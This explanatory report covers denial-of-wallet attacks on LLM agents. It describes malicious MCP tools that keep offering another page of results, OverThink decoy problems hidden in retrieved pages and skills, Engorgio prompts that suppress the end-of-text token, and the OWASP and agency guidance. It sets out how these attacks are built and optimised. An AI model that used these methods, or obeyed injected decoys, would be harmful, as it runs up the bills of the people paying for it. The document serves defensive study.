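# Denial-of-wallet and unbounded-consumption attacks on agent applications

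## What is a denial-of-wallet attack on an agent?

A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's usage bill or uses up a quota the victim has paid for. The name comes from cloud computing, where customers pay for what their programs use. It now also covers applications built on large language models, because model providers charge for the text a model reads and writes. Agents are especially exposed. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, so the number of paid steps in a request is not fixed in advance.

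*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which an attacker controls an outside document search tool. A user asks an agent to find a report on a data breach, and the agent sends the tool a query. The tool returns a page padded with useless text, which mentions 200 partial matches and suggests continuing on page 2. The agent asks for page 2. The request is ordinary, the reply has the format that the tool declared, and reading on is sensible, but the attacker can promise another page for as long as the agent keeps asking.

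A denial-of-wallet attack can work even when the agent completes its task. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built tools that return the real result, unchanged, only after a long series of calls. The user gets a correct answer and has no reason to complain, but whoever pays for the model is billed many times the normal amount.

### What the provider charges for

Providers count text in tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word; an average web page is 2,500 tokens and a long research paper is 125,000. Providers charge in dollars per million tokens, with separate rates for input (everything sent to the model in a call) and output (everything the model generates). OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same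 prices for the model in its title. At these rates, output costs five times as much per token as input, but a long agent run usually uses far more input than output.

Many models generate reasoning tokens while they work towards an answer. OpenAI hides these from the developer but bills them as output, and says a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. At $40 per million output tokens, a 300-token answer costs 1.2 cents. If the model first reasons for 10,000 tokens, the same answer costs 41 cents. A developer can cap the tokens generated in a call, but if the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the developer pays for the input and the reasoning and receives no answer.

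Tools can carry their own fees. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per thousand web searches, plus the model's usual rates for the text the searches return.

These charges mount up because one task can take many model calls, each with a longer context than the last. The software that runs the agent, known as the host, assembles a context from the instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the host run an outside function such as a search or a database query. The host runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the host stops the cycle.

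Many hosts connect to tools run by other parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. MCP recommends that the receiving software check a structured result against the format the tool has declared. This check doesn't limit cost, because a result can match the format and still be long or contain a request for another call. MCP also doesn't specify how much of the conversation goes into the model's next call. Zhang and colleagues explain that the July 2026 version of the protocol makes each request self-contained but leaves the host to assemble the conversation. Some hosts resend the history themselves, while others let the model provider store it. In both cases, old tool results that stay in the context count as input again on the next call.

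### Why a loop costs more than its number of steps suggests

Suppose that the first input has P tokens, that each tool result adds T tokens, and that the host keeps everything. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number n reads P + (n−1)T. Over N calls the model reads

N·P + T·N(N−1)/2

input tokens. The first term grows in step with the number of calls. The second grows with its square, because the model reads the first result N−1 times, the second result N−2 times, and so on down to the last.

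Suppose each call reads a prompt of P = 2,000 tokens plus all earlier results, each T = 1,000 tokens long. Twenty calls read 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000 tokens, which cost $2.30 at an assumed $10 per million, OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra. Forty calls read 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000 tokens and cost $8.60, so doubling the steps multiplies the cost by 3.7. If the host instead dropped each result once the next call had read it, the two runs would cost $0.59 and $1.19, and doubling the steps would roughly double the cost.

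These values are modest. Anthropic's ready-made browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to a request before the agent opens a page, and a large documentation page has about 25,000 tokens. With T = 25,000, twenty calls read 4.79 million tokens and cost $47.90. The last call reads 477,000 tokens, which still fits in the one-million-token context that Anthropic offers on its recent models at the ordinary rate. The context limit would therefore stop such a run only after it had become expensive. The formula also leaves out output charges and the model's own messages, which the host usually keeps as well.

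Caching reduces the cost. A provider can store text it has already processed and charge less when the same text is sent again. This works well for an agent loop because each context begins with the whole previous one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store new text for 30 minutes and $1 per million to read it back. If caching works perfectly, the host pays to store each token once and pays the lower rate for every later reading. The table applies these rates to the example with P = 2,000 and T = 1,000.

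| Calls | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with perfect caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.65 | $0.19 |
| 20 | 230,000 | $2.30 | $0.47 |
| 40 | 860,000 | $8.60 | $1.33 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $51.50 | $6.31 |

At forty calls, caching removes about 85% of the input bill. It lowers the price of rereading tokens, but the number of tokens reread still grows with the square of the number of calls, so going from forty calls to a hundred multiplies the cached cost by 4.7. Cached tokens are even cheaper on newer models, at a twentieth of the input price on GPT-6.2 Astra and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Multiplying a token count by the full input price therefore greatly overstates the damage to a host that caches well.

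An attacker can partly control how much a host saves through caching. Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes or an hour, depending on what the customer paid to store it. If a tool took longer than that to reply, the host would have to pay the higher rate for the whole context again. Caching also gives no discount on output, so it offers little protection against an attack that makes the model write or reason at length.

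### Who attacks, and who pays

The attacker may be a user of the application. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies business software sold by subscription, where the customer pays a fee unrelated to model use and the software company pays the model provider for tokens. A malicious customer can give the company's agent a task that continues long after the useful work is finished, at no extra charge to the customer. In the paper's attack, the customer also supplies a tool, because the service lets customers propose MCP tools for the company to review. The prompt and the tool each look harmless, and they keep the agent running only when combined.

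An attacker can put text in a web page or document and wait for an agent to retrieve it, without needing an account with the application. Placing instructions in such content is called indirect prompt injection. The text need not divert the agent from its task. In the OverThink attack, which Zhou and colleagues compare with their own, the retrieved text contains a decoy problem. The model spends reasoning tokens on the decoy and still answers the user's question correctly. The attacker has little control after publishing the page, and usually cannot see which agents read it or what they do next.

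A tool supplier has much more control, because the tool receives input from the agent at every call and can adjust its next reply. One attack that Zhang and colleagues built starts with small results and returns larger ones as the agent keeps calling, treating each new call as a sign that the last result went unnoticed. The supplier needs no password, no access to the victim's files and no knowledge of the hidden instructions. But the host must already have accepted the tool, and the agent must have an ordinary reason to call it. An attacker can also take over an honest supplier's tool. Skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads to perform a kind of task, allow a similar attack. Third parties often write them, and a skill's author can include needlessly expensive procedures.

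Who pays depends on the contract more than on where the attacker stands:

- The application's owner pays if it buys tokens and offers the agent free or for a fixed fee. This is the arrangement in *OverServe*, and any of the attackers above can exploit it.
- The user pays if the agent runs on the user's own account with a model provider, as a programmer's coding agent may. The likely attackers are then authors of content and suppliers of tools, since a user who pays by the token gains nothing from a larger bill.
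- The model provider bears the cost if it sells the agent itself for a flat monthly fee. Extra work then uses computing capacity that earns nothing, up to the limit of the plan. If an outsider caused the work, the user also loses part of the allowance.

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines is not billed for tokens, but an attack still consumes electricity and takes capacity from other users. Zhou and colleagues measured both in their experiments, along with the tokens used.

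### Neighbouring problems

A denial-of-service attack is meant to make a service unavailable. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the service may keep running throughout, which lets the bill grow. Zhang and colleagues point out that with a spending cap, the attack can use up the budget and interrupt the task, while without one, the cost keeps rising. A cap therefore turns a financial loss into an outage, which may be better for a small firm but worse for a hospital.

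In October 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on managing token use. They told organisations to prepare for both "denial-of-tokens" and "denial-of-wallet" attacks, according to *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026). A Chinese-language news report, *AI代理人引發安全擔憂 國際網路安全局發布Token消耗指南* (吳, 2026), describes a denial-of-wallet attack as sending complex or looping queries to use up an organisation's quota or budget, so that legitimate services can no longer run. On that description, the attacker may care more about the outage than about the victim's financial loss.

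Some writers stretch the term to cover theft. The consultancy Thoughtworks applies "denial-of-wallet" to a campaign in which criminals stole developers' API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid model, and resold the access. This also raises the victim's bill, but the thief wants the model's output and loses access when the victim cancels the key. An attacker who works through a prompt, a page or a tool doesn't need the key, so cancelling it would only shut down the victim's own application. One case in between is LeechHijack, an attack mentioned by Zhang and colleagues, in which an MCP tool gets the victim's agent to do unauthorised work. The attacker gains free computation without stealing a key.

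Accidents can produce the same bill as an attack. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool builds up its context in the same way as one led on by a malicious tool, and the provider charges the same for both. The owner often could not tell from the invoice alone which had happened. A hard limit, which stops further work when the agent reaches it, limits the loss in both cases, but the cause matters a good deal when deciding whether to remove the tool.

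### Measuring the damage

Researchers usually report an amplification factor, the resources used under attack divided by some baseline. Studies differ in both the resource and the baseline they use, so the factors are easy to misread.

Zhou and colleagues measure output amplification, which is the number of tokens a model generates for a query when the tool is malicious, divided by the number it generates when the tool is benign. Their largest factor is 658, from a model that averaged 57,255 tokens under attack and 87 without it. The factor is so high in large part because the baseline is tiny. At $40 per million output tokens, the attacked query would cost $2.29 and the normal one about a third of a cent. If a task normally needed 5,000 output tokens, the same extra cost would produce a factor of only about 12.

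Zhang and colleagues measure input amplification, and their baseline lies inside the attacked run. They add up the input tokens of every call in a session and divide by the input tokens of the first call:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁

where pᵢ is the input of call number i. In the worked example above, the factor is 230,000 / 2,000 = 115 for twenty calls and 430 for forty. An honest tool that returned twenty useful pages would score exactly the same. The measure shows how much rereading a session involved, and by itself it cannot show that anyone caused the rereading on purpose. For that, the researchers need to run honest sessions alongside the attacked ones, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their highest factor, 14,293, therefore does not mean that their attack was some twenty times worse than the one with a factor of 658. The most expensive session for which they could calculate a price came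 to $3.40.

Yu and colleagues mostly count tool calls, and they use two baselines. The first is the original task without the attacker's prompt and tool. The second includes both, but the service has no background work outstanding, so the agent can finish normally. Using both baselines helps separate the calls added by an extra check from those added by repeating it. The number of calls is only a rough guide to monetary cost, however, because the context grows and the model processes far more input on the fortieth call than on the first.

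None of these factors includes what the attacker spent. The ratio of the victim's extra cost to the attacker's cost indicates whether an attack is cheap enough to be worth repeating. In the forty-call example, a malicious tool sends 39 results of about 4,000 characters each. Serving that much text costs a tiny fraction of a cent, while the victim's input bill without caching is $8.60, so the ratio is well into the thousands on running costs alone. Preparation can cost far more. Zhou and colleagues used one language model to search for wordings that worked on others, and Yu and colleagues had a group of agents write prompts and tools and test them on the victim. An attacker must also get the tool accepted somewhere. Most of these costs come at the start, so the cost per victim falls as more agents call the tool.

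If a customer pays $20 a month for the application and each attacked request costs the software company $8.60, the company starts to lose money on that customer at the third request. With perfect caching, each request costs $1.33 and the losses start at the sixteenth.

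## Where did the idea come from, and how does OWASP define it?

Attackers could run up a company's computing bill before anyone sold access to language models. This kind of attack was first called "economic denial of sustainability". *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) dates the term to 2008 and credits it to "Hoffman", apparently meaning the security writer Christofer Hoff. The victim was a business that let its cloud provider add capacity whenever traffic rose. An attacker could send traffic that looked like it came from ordinary customers, and the business would pay for the capacity added to serve it. The website stayed up, but revenue from real customers did not cover the cost.

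According to Dorsett and colleagues, "denial of wallet" became a separate category in the mid-2010s, when cloud companies began to sell computing in much smaller units. Amazon introduced its Lambda service in 2014, and Microsoft followed in 2016 and Google in 2017. The customer uploads a function, a short program that does one job such as resizing a picture, and the provider runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. Developers call this serverless because the customer neither rents nor manages the servers that run the function.

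Dorsett and colleagues say that denial of wallet differs from the older attack because it targets the bill rather than the service's availability. But they also say that the older attack doesn't have to interrupt the service. The clearer difference is that the victim paid for rented capacity in 2008 and pays for each run of a function in the serverless case.

### How an attack can succeed while the service stays up

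Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) describe their paper *Denial of Wallet* as the first academic analysis of the attack. They define the attack as the intentional, mass and continual invocation (running) of serverless functions, which exhausts the victim's finances by inflating the usage bill.

When a request reaches a web address connected to a function, the platform runs the function in a new or reused container, which is an isolated space, and charges for the time taken. If a thousand requests arrive together, the platform can start a thousand containers. The same flood would overwhelm an ordinary server and visibly shut out real customers, but the size of the machine would limit how much work the attacker could cause. Automatic scaling removes that limit, and the owner pays for the extra work.

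The attacker can also make each run longer. When Kelly and colleagues wrote, platforms billed in units of 100 milliseconds and most commonly stopped a function after five minutes, so an input that kept a function busy until the timeout would turn a one-unit charge into 3,000 units. Two older attacks on servers could do this. One exploits regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, because some patterns take exponentially longer to check as the input grows. The other is a short file in which each item consists of ten copies of the item before it, so ten items expand into a billion copies when a program reads the file. In both attacks a small input causes a lot of paid work, as does a short text that makes a model reason at length.

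Some functions start without a direct request, as when a picture arriving in a storage folder triggers the function that processes it. Kelly and colleagues describe an attacker who creates many fake accounts on a website and gives each one the largest profile picture allowed. Every account triggers the functions that set up a profile, and every picture makes another function run longer. The owner pays for work that starts inside its own system, much as it does when an agent retrieves a page that an attacker has prepared.

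### Floods and leeches

A flood sends as many requests as possible in a short time. The usual defence is a firewall that limits how many requests each internet address may send, but the limit is hard to choose because a strict one also turns away customers on a busy day. Kelly and colleagues propose a slower attack they call a leech, a program that triggers functions indefinitely at a rate too low to exceed any reasonable limit. A slow attack can work because the bill keeps growing for as long as the requests continue, whereas an ordinary denial-of-service attack has to use up the victim's resources at one time.

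A leech that sends one request every five seconds makes 518,400 requests in 30 days. A flood at 10,000 requests per second, a rate Amazon's gateway could handle in 2021, would deliver the same number in about 52 seconds. If every run costs the same, the two attacks cost the victim the same amount, but only the flood stands out on a traffic graph. The attacker can also spread leeches over many machines. Some firewalls adjust their limits to recent traffic, so an attacker who raises the rate gradually can cause such a firewall to treat the new level as normal.

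Kelly and colleagues imagine a motive closer to sabotage than to extortion. A competitor uses a leech to create false demand for a start-up's service. The start-up pays the larger bill, mistakes the traffic for growth and perhaps borrows money to expand. When the competitor stops the leech, the start-up loses these apparent customers but still owes any money it borrowed.

Nobody had publicly recorded a real attack for Kelly and colleagues to study. They compared costs on the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM platforms, and built an imitation platform where an attack could not produce a real bill. Their simulations covered functions that accept files of any size and run longer on larger files, as well as the damage a leech could do. Dorsett and colleagues report that in later simulations, requests sent every few seconds for a month added hundreds or thousands of dollars to the bill.

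Researchers have since built DoWTS, a simulator that generates attack data, and detection systems such as Gringotts and DoWNet, which use deep learning and anomaly detection to identify malicious traffic. Dorsett and colleagues say the lack of real-world data remains a problem. They suggest that companies often fail to recognise the attacks, and that neither companies nor cloud providers disclose them. Their March 2025 literature search found only ten papers that met their criteria. A detector trained only on simulated attacks may miss patterns its designers did not think of.

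Detecting attacks by traffic pattern is even less promising for agents, because an attacker needs so few requests. If a serverless leech runs up $1,000 with 518,400 requests, each request costs the victim about a fifth of a cent. In the earlier example of an agent that makes forty model calls, a single request costs $8.60 without caching, more than 4,000 times as much. One such request an hour, too few for a firewall that counts requests to block, would cost the owner $6,192 over 30 days, or about $960 with perfect caching.

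The personal blog post *Non-Obvious Denial of Service* applied the idea to language models in 2021, the same year as Kelly and colleagues' paper. It suggested the name "cash drain attack" and singled out services that call an expensive model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, where an attacker's small spending on web requests makes the organisation spend much more on the model. Other names have followed. In *Token Torching*, Stevens uses the title phrase for a type of denial-of-wallet attack that forces an AI system to use up tokens, time and money.

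### OWASP's 2025 definition

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. Kelly and colleagues cite its report on serverless computing as one of the earliest publications to use the phrase "denial of wallet". OWASP later began a separate Top 10 for applications built on large language models, which originally included "Model Denial of Service", a category for attacks that overload a model. The 2025 edition replaced it with "Unbounded Consumption", ranked tenth. In *Beyond DoS*, Sauter explains the change as a move to a broader range of threats, including financial loss and model theft.

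OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the weakness as an application that allows users to conduct "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". An inference is a use of a trained model to produce an output. The entry has seven examples:

| OWASP's example | What the attacker does | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length input flood | Sends many inputs of different lengths | Slow or unavailable service |
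| Denial of wallet | Starts a high volume of operations that the victim pays for | Unsustainable cost |
| Continuous input overflow | Keeps sending more text than the model can read in one call | Slow or disrupted service |
| Resource-intensive queries | Sends unusually demanding queries | Long processing times, possible failure |
| Model extraction | Collects enough answers to copy part of the model | Stolen intellectual property |
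| Functional model replication | Uses the model's answers to train another model | An equivalent model in other hands |
| Side-channel attacks | Exploits the filtering of inputs to learn about the model's internal values and design | Stolen technical information |

Only the second example is mainly about money, though a flood or a demanding query would also raise the bill of any owner who pays by the token. That example's wording still reflects the serverless attack, in which a high volume of operations caused the damage. A language model can be expensive even at low volume. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* mentions a prompt that asks for a minimum number of tokens in the answer. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a single query to an agent with a malicious tool multiplied the model's output.

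The definition also assumes that the attacker is a user. This fits the malicious customer in *OverServe*, but not the supplier of a search tool who keeps promising another page of results. In that case, the user may never learn what happened. Both attacks work because nothing stops the agent from spending, but a developer who took OWASP's definition literally might set limits for each user and never consider the spending a tool can trigger.

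### Does model theft belong in the same category?

OWASP groups billing attacks with model theft because both depend on the same class of vulnerability. The grouping has some merit, since a service that lets one account send unlimited queries is open to a customer who wants to waste the owner's money and to a rival who wants to copy the model. Request quotas and logs that reveal unusual use hinder both attacks.

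Denial of wallet and model copying have different economics, however. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of common software weaknesses, describes a more general flaw in which an attacker can make a product consume excessive resources without investing equivalent work, and it calls the attacker's influence "asymmetric". Denial of wallet fits this description. But someone who copies a model through its paid interface may pay full price for every answer. In that case, the provider makes money on each query and loses only because of what the customer does with the answers.

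The protective measures differ as well. Suppose a rival sends 100,000 short questions and trains a new model on the replies. A limit on tokens per request would not affect the rival, but a limit on the number of requests might stop the copying. For an attacker who needs only a few very expensive requests, the token limit might work and the request limit would not. OWASP recommends hiding the detailed probabilities that a model assigns to possible words, and watermarking its output so that the owner can recognise unauthorised use. Both measures address copying but would not reduce an inflated bill.

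The rest of the entry contains little about cost. It recommends fifteen measures, including limits on input size, requests per user and the number of actions, but none explicitly caps spending or the number of tokens a model may generate. Only two of the ten references are about exhausting resources. One covers an incident at the software company Sourcegraph, and the other is a paper on sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Most of the others deal with copying, leaking or protecting models. The category is useful as a reminder that an application needs limits, but it gives developers little help in deciding which limits would control their costs.

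### The 2026 edition

OWASP published a new edition in early August 2026 and moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, notes that more than a week later, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

The new entry is much closer to the problem agents face. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the application-security company Invicti, OWASP shifted the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry. The summary quotes the entry's central claim that attackers "can trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Reasoning models, requests that include images or sound, and chains of tools connected through MCP can all multiply the cost of one input. *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* (jj900314, 2026) adds that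 the entry lists "Large-Context Abuse" as a risk, and connects it with repeatedly rereading a growing context.

Invicti reports that OWASP no longer considers request limits sufficient on their own. The entry now calls for spending caps, token-aware cost controls, and circuit breakers that halt an agent when its consumption becomes abnormal.

OWASP has widened the category to include stolen credentials as a way to trigger expensive computation, so running a model with a company's stolen key now falls under the same heading as using a tool to keep an agent busy. Model theft apparently remains in the category too, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* includes model cloning in its description. A count of "unbounded consumption" incidents could therefore include very few denial-of-wallet attacks in the sense used here.

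OWASP's 2026 ranking is the first to draw on incident records. Earlier editions relied on the votes of security practitioners. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and had enough detail to classify 6,639. The vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described the new method in OWASP's September announcement (2026) as testing the community's expertise against real-world incidents.

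Incident data carries a quarter of the weight in the ranking, so it can move an entry without overturning the practitioners' vote. Practitioners put prompt injection first, and it stayed there even though the incident data alone would have dropped it from the top ten. OWASP says developers defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the incident databases. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

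Sources give different reasons for the rise of Unbounded Consumption. Invicti credits the new emphasis on cost asymmetry. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributed the move to the resources and costs required to tackle the problem. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says the incident data raised the category above where the vote alone would have placed it. All of these could be true, because voters may have responded to rising costs and the incident data may have raised the category further.

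Even if Superblocks is right, the rise is weak evidence that denial-of-wallet attacks are common. Public vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws, such as a bug that lets a long input crash a model server, whether or not anyone has exploited them. A company that received an unexpectedly large bill from its model provider would have no particular reason to report it there. The sixth place shows that the category has more weight than before in practitioners' judgments and the incident record taken together, but it doesn't measure how much money attackers have cost anyone.

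### Where agents fit

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with contributions from more than 100 people in the industry. The 2026 list for language-model applications distinguishes its scope from that of the agentic list. According to Invicti, the language-model list covers models used as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, call tools and keep memory between sessions. OWASP considers neither list complete by itself, and the entry on Unbounded Consumption refers readers to the agentic list.

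The malicious search tool shows why the reference is necessary. The bill grows because the model reads too many tokens, a problem on the first list, but this happens because the agent trusts a tool's suggestion to continue, which belongs on the second. A team that secured only the model's interface might cap the length of each answer and leave the number of calls unlimited.

Eilon Cohen, whom ReversingLabs quotes on the new edition, makes a similar point about limits on the chat window. One user request can become "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes", so the number of requests is a poor measure of the work they trigger. Cohen wants budgets for each user and session, as well as limits on an agent's steps and tool calls. Such limits also contain accidents, which makes them easier to justify to a company that doubts anyone would attack it.

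### The guidance from five national agencies

*Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*, the October 2026 guidance mentioned earlier, starts from a different concern. It treats tokens largely as a supply that an organisation may run out of. gHale reports that the agencies consider this supply harder to plan for than conventional software licences, which are priced per user.

The guidance presents attacks as one of several reasons tokens might run short, and much of its advice would apply even without an attacker. The agencies tell organisations to learn how token use affects cost and availability, to cut unnecessary use through caching and better prompts, and to set alerts for unusual activity or an approaching limit. They also advise operators of critical infrastructure to identify the essential functions that depend on AI services and plan for reduced availability.

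The agencies call such attacks "denial-of-tokens", which suggests using up an allowance, or "denial-of-wallet", which suggests running up a bill. Which of these happens depends largely on the victim's contract. The same looping query leads to a larger invoice for a company that pays by the token and an interruption in service for one that has bought a fixed number of tokens.

The agencies recommend dividing AI capacity into three levels of priority for use during shortages. 吳 reports that cyber defence and security incident response come first, followed by core work such as compliance and policy analysis. Everyday tasks such as writing emails come last, and an organisation can restrict them when demand is high. This order would protect the security team's tools from an attack on an email assistant, as long as the assistant cannot use the capacity reserved for those tools. It would give less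 protection against an attack on the security tools themselves, because an agent that investigates suspicious messages has to read text written by attackers and would have first claim on the organisation's tokens.

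## How can text make a model reason or write at excessive length?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, including a special token that marks the end of the text. It stops when it picks that marker or reaches a length limit. A reasoning model has a second marker, which ends the reasoning and begins the answer. Text that delays either marker makes a single call more expensive. Some attacks target the markers directly, often with strings of tokens that are meaningless to a person. Others give the model a problem that takes a long time to work through.

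### From sponge examples to Engorgio

In 2020, before most applications used language models, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to increase the energy and time a neural network uses. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) quotes their observation that inputs of the same size can make a network draw "very different amounts of time and energy". Part of the difference arises because some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves few zeros inside the network takes more energy to process. With text, an attacker could also fit more tokens into a sentence of the same length.

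According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples raised energy use and delay about thirtyfold on language models whose internals the attacker could inspect. One input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) moved the attack to training, where someone who controls a few of a model's updates can increase its energy use and delay on every input.

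Sponge examples work less well on chatbots. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, explain that the early attacks targeted the kind of model used for translation, which uses cross-attention to compare each new word with the input. Extra input tokens therefore added computation to every step. Modern chat models lack cross-attention, so Engorgio instead tries to keep the model from producing the end marker.

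The attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engorgio adds up the probability of the end marker at every position in the text and adjusts a 32-token prompt to reduce the total. Because tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, it adjusts the odds of choosing each vocabulary token at each position in the prompt. After at most 300 rounds, it takes the prompt that these odds favour. A second term in the calculation rewards text that the model would be likely to continue, which helps keep the output on its planned course.

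Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On LLaMA-30B, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, ordinary prompts produced an average of 622 tokens and Engorgio prompts produced 2,019. Output grew most on a model called Samantha, from 314 tokens to 3,952 under a limit of 4,096. Under a limit of 1,024, its output only quadrupled, so much of the amplification factor reflects the limit the experimenters chose. When simply asked for a longer answer, Samantha wrote less than it did for ordinary prompts.

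The attack weakens when the model chooses its tokens more randomly. On StableLM, 98% of outputs reached the limit at a low randomness setting and 33% at a higher one. Adding a plain request for a long answer raised the 33% to 83%. The researchers also attacked a StableLM service they had set up on rented machines, where one attacker among ten users lengthened the queue significantly. They did not measure whether the long outputs were useful answers.

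A service could reject prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a model assigns low probability. Dong and colleagues found that such a filter also blocked too many real users, because their prompts can be unusual too. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested an input detector that caught every Engorgio prompt and flagged no ordinary questions. Those questions came from benchmarks, which are tidier than what real users write, so the two results could both be right.

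### OverThink hides the work in the reasoning

Reasoning models let attackers add cost without spoiling the answer, since providers often hide the reasoning. To use OverThink, the decoy attack described earlier, an attacker must control a page that an application will retrieve and be able to query the target model or a similar one, but doesn't need the model's weights. Kumar, Roh and colleagues first published *OverThink* in February 2025 and have since extended the attack to newer models.

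How hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how well it works as a decoy. A sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took an average of 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when they can check many small steps, find a mistake and go back. Their usual decoy is a Markov decision process, a textbook exercise in which the solver calculates the value of several states from lists of moves and rewards. The exercise takes a lot of repetitive arithmetic but no special insight.

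The attacker then improves the decoy by trial and error. Because the same text can produce very different amounts of reasoning, a program tests each version several times and scores it by the average logarithm of the token count. The logarithm keeps small, random differences from influencing the search. A language model reads some of the best versions and writes new ones, and the cycle repeats.

The decoy also has to stay out of the visible answer. When the researchers told a model to solve the decoy problem without mentioning it, the model tended to ignore it. Their final versions give a plausible reason for solving the problem and let the result change only a trivial detail of the answer. The attacker can paste one generic text into any page or, with more effort, write the decoy into a particular page so that the information the user needs seems to depend on it.

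Kumar and colleagues tried the generic text on nine models. The table gives results for seven of them on 100 factual questions from FreshQA, which the researchers paired with Wikipedia pages.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Growth | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% → 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 13× | 76% → 72% |
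| Grok | 960 | 10,590 | 11× | 73% → 70% |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 6× | 84% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 6× | 89% → 87% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 5× | 78% → 83% |
| Mistral | 1,050 | 3,600 | 3× | 60% → 60% |

The paper's highest figure, 46×, comes from o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The ratio is that high because SQuAD questions normally need very little reasoning. The attack added about 7,300 output tokens per SQuAD question and 6,600 per FreshQA question. At $40 per million output tokens, the extra cost per question is nearly the same, at 29 cents for SQuAD and 26 cents for FreshQA.

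The attack had less effect on stories that require several steps of deduction. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on one such task rose only from 440 to 600 tokens. Accuracy on these tasks sometimes fell, as with Claude 3.7 on murder mysteries (80% to 66%), and sometimes rose. There were only about 50 stories of each type, so a few answers either way account for much of these changes.

A decoy tailored to the page containing it raised GPT-5's reasoning from about 600 tokens to 15,500 without making the model's answers less accurate. It was easier to notice than a generic decoy, because 90% of the answers were free of decoy material on the researchers' scale, compared with 100% for the generic one. Even an answer rated free of it could look slightly odd, such as a correct reply about Mars landings that contained a stray "true".

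Decoys optimised on one model often worked on others. Those optimised on o1 made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12 times as long, slightly more than decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself did. Decoys optimised on o1-mini only tripled the length of o1's reasoning. An attacker who publishes one page for many unknown agents can therefore expect the cost to vary widely from agent to agent.

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in project descriptions, code and skills for coding agents, and every program still passed its tests. Because these agents make several calls per task, the figures cover whole tasks. With a poisoned skill, reasoning tokens rose 12.7-fold in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 and 2.8-fold in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Code's other output also more than quadrupled, from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens. Some agents wrote scripts to solve the decoy instead of reasoning through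 it, so counting only reasoning tokens would understate the bill.

### Which defences worked against OverThink?

Three products that screen text for malicious instructions let all the decoys through. A calculation exercise contains none of the forbidden requests or strange strings that such products usually look for.

The researchers then had GPT-4o remove irrelevant text before the reasoning model saw it. This removed the tailored decoys, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% because the filter also removed useful information. With the generic decoy, reasoning stayed at 3,030 tokens and accuracy fell to zero, apparently because the filter kept the decoy and removed the story.

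Paraphrasing the retrieved text did better. The generic attack had raised reasoning from 540 tokens to 3,710, and paraphrasing cut it to 250, though accuracy fell to 50%. With tailored decoys, reasoning after paraphrasing was 820 tokens and accuracy fell to 40%. Kumar and colleagues call the existing defences largely ineffective, which seems too harsh on paraphrasing if the aim is to control cost. The main difficulty may be the cost of paraphrasing itself. Rewriting a 7,000-token page generates about 7,000 tokens, roughly as many as the attack added to o1, and the application would have to rewrite every page, poisoned or not. It would need a much cheaper model for the rewriting.

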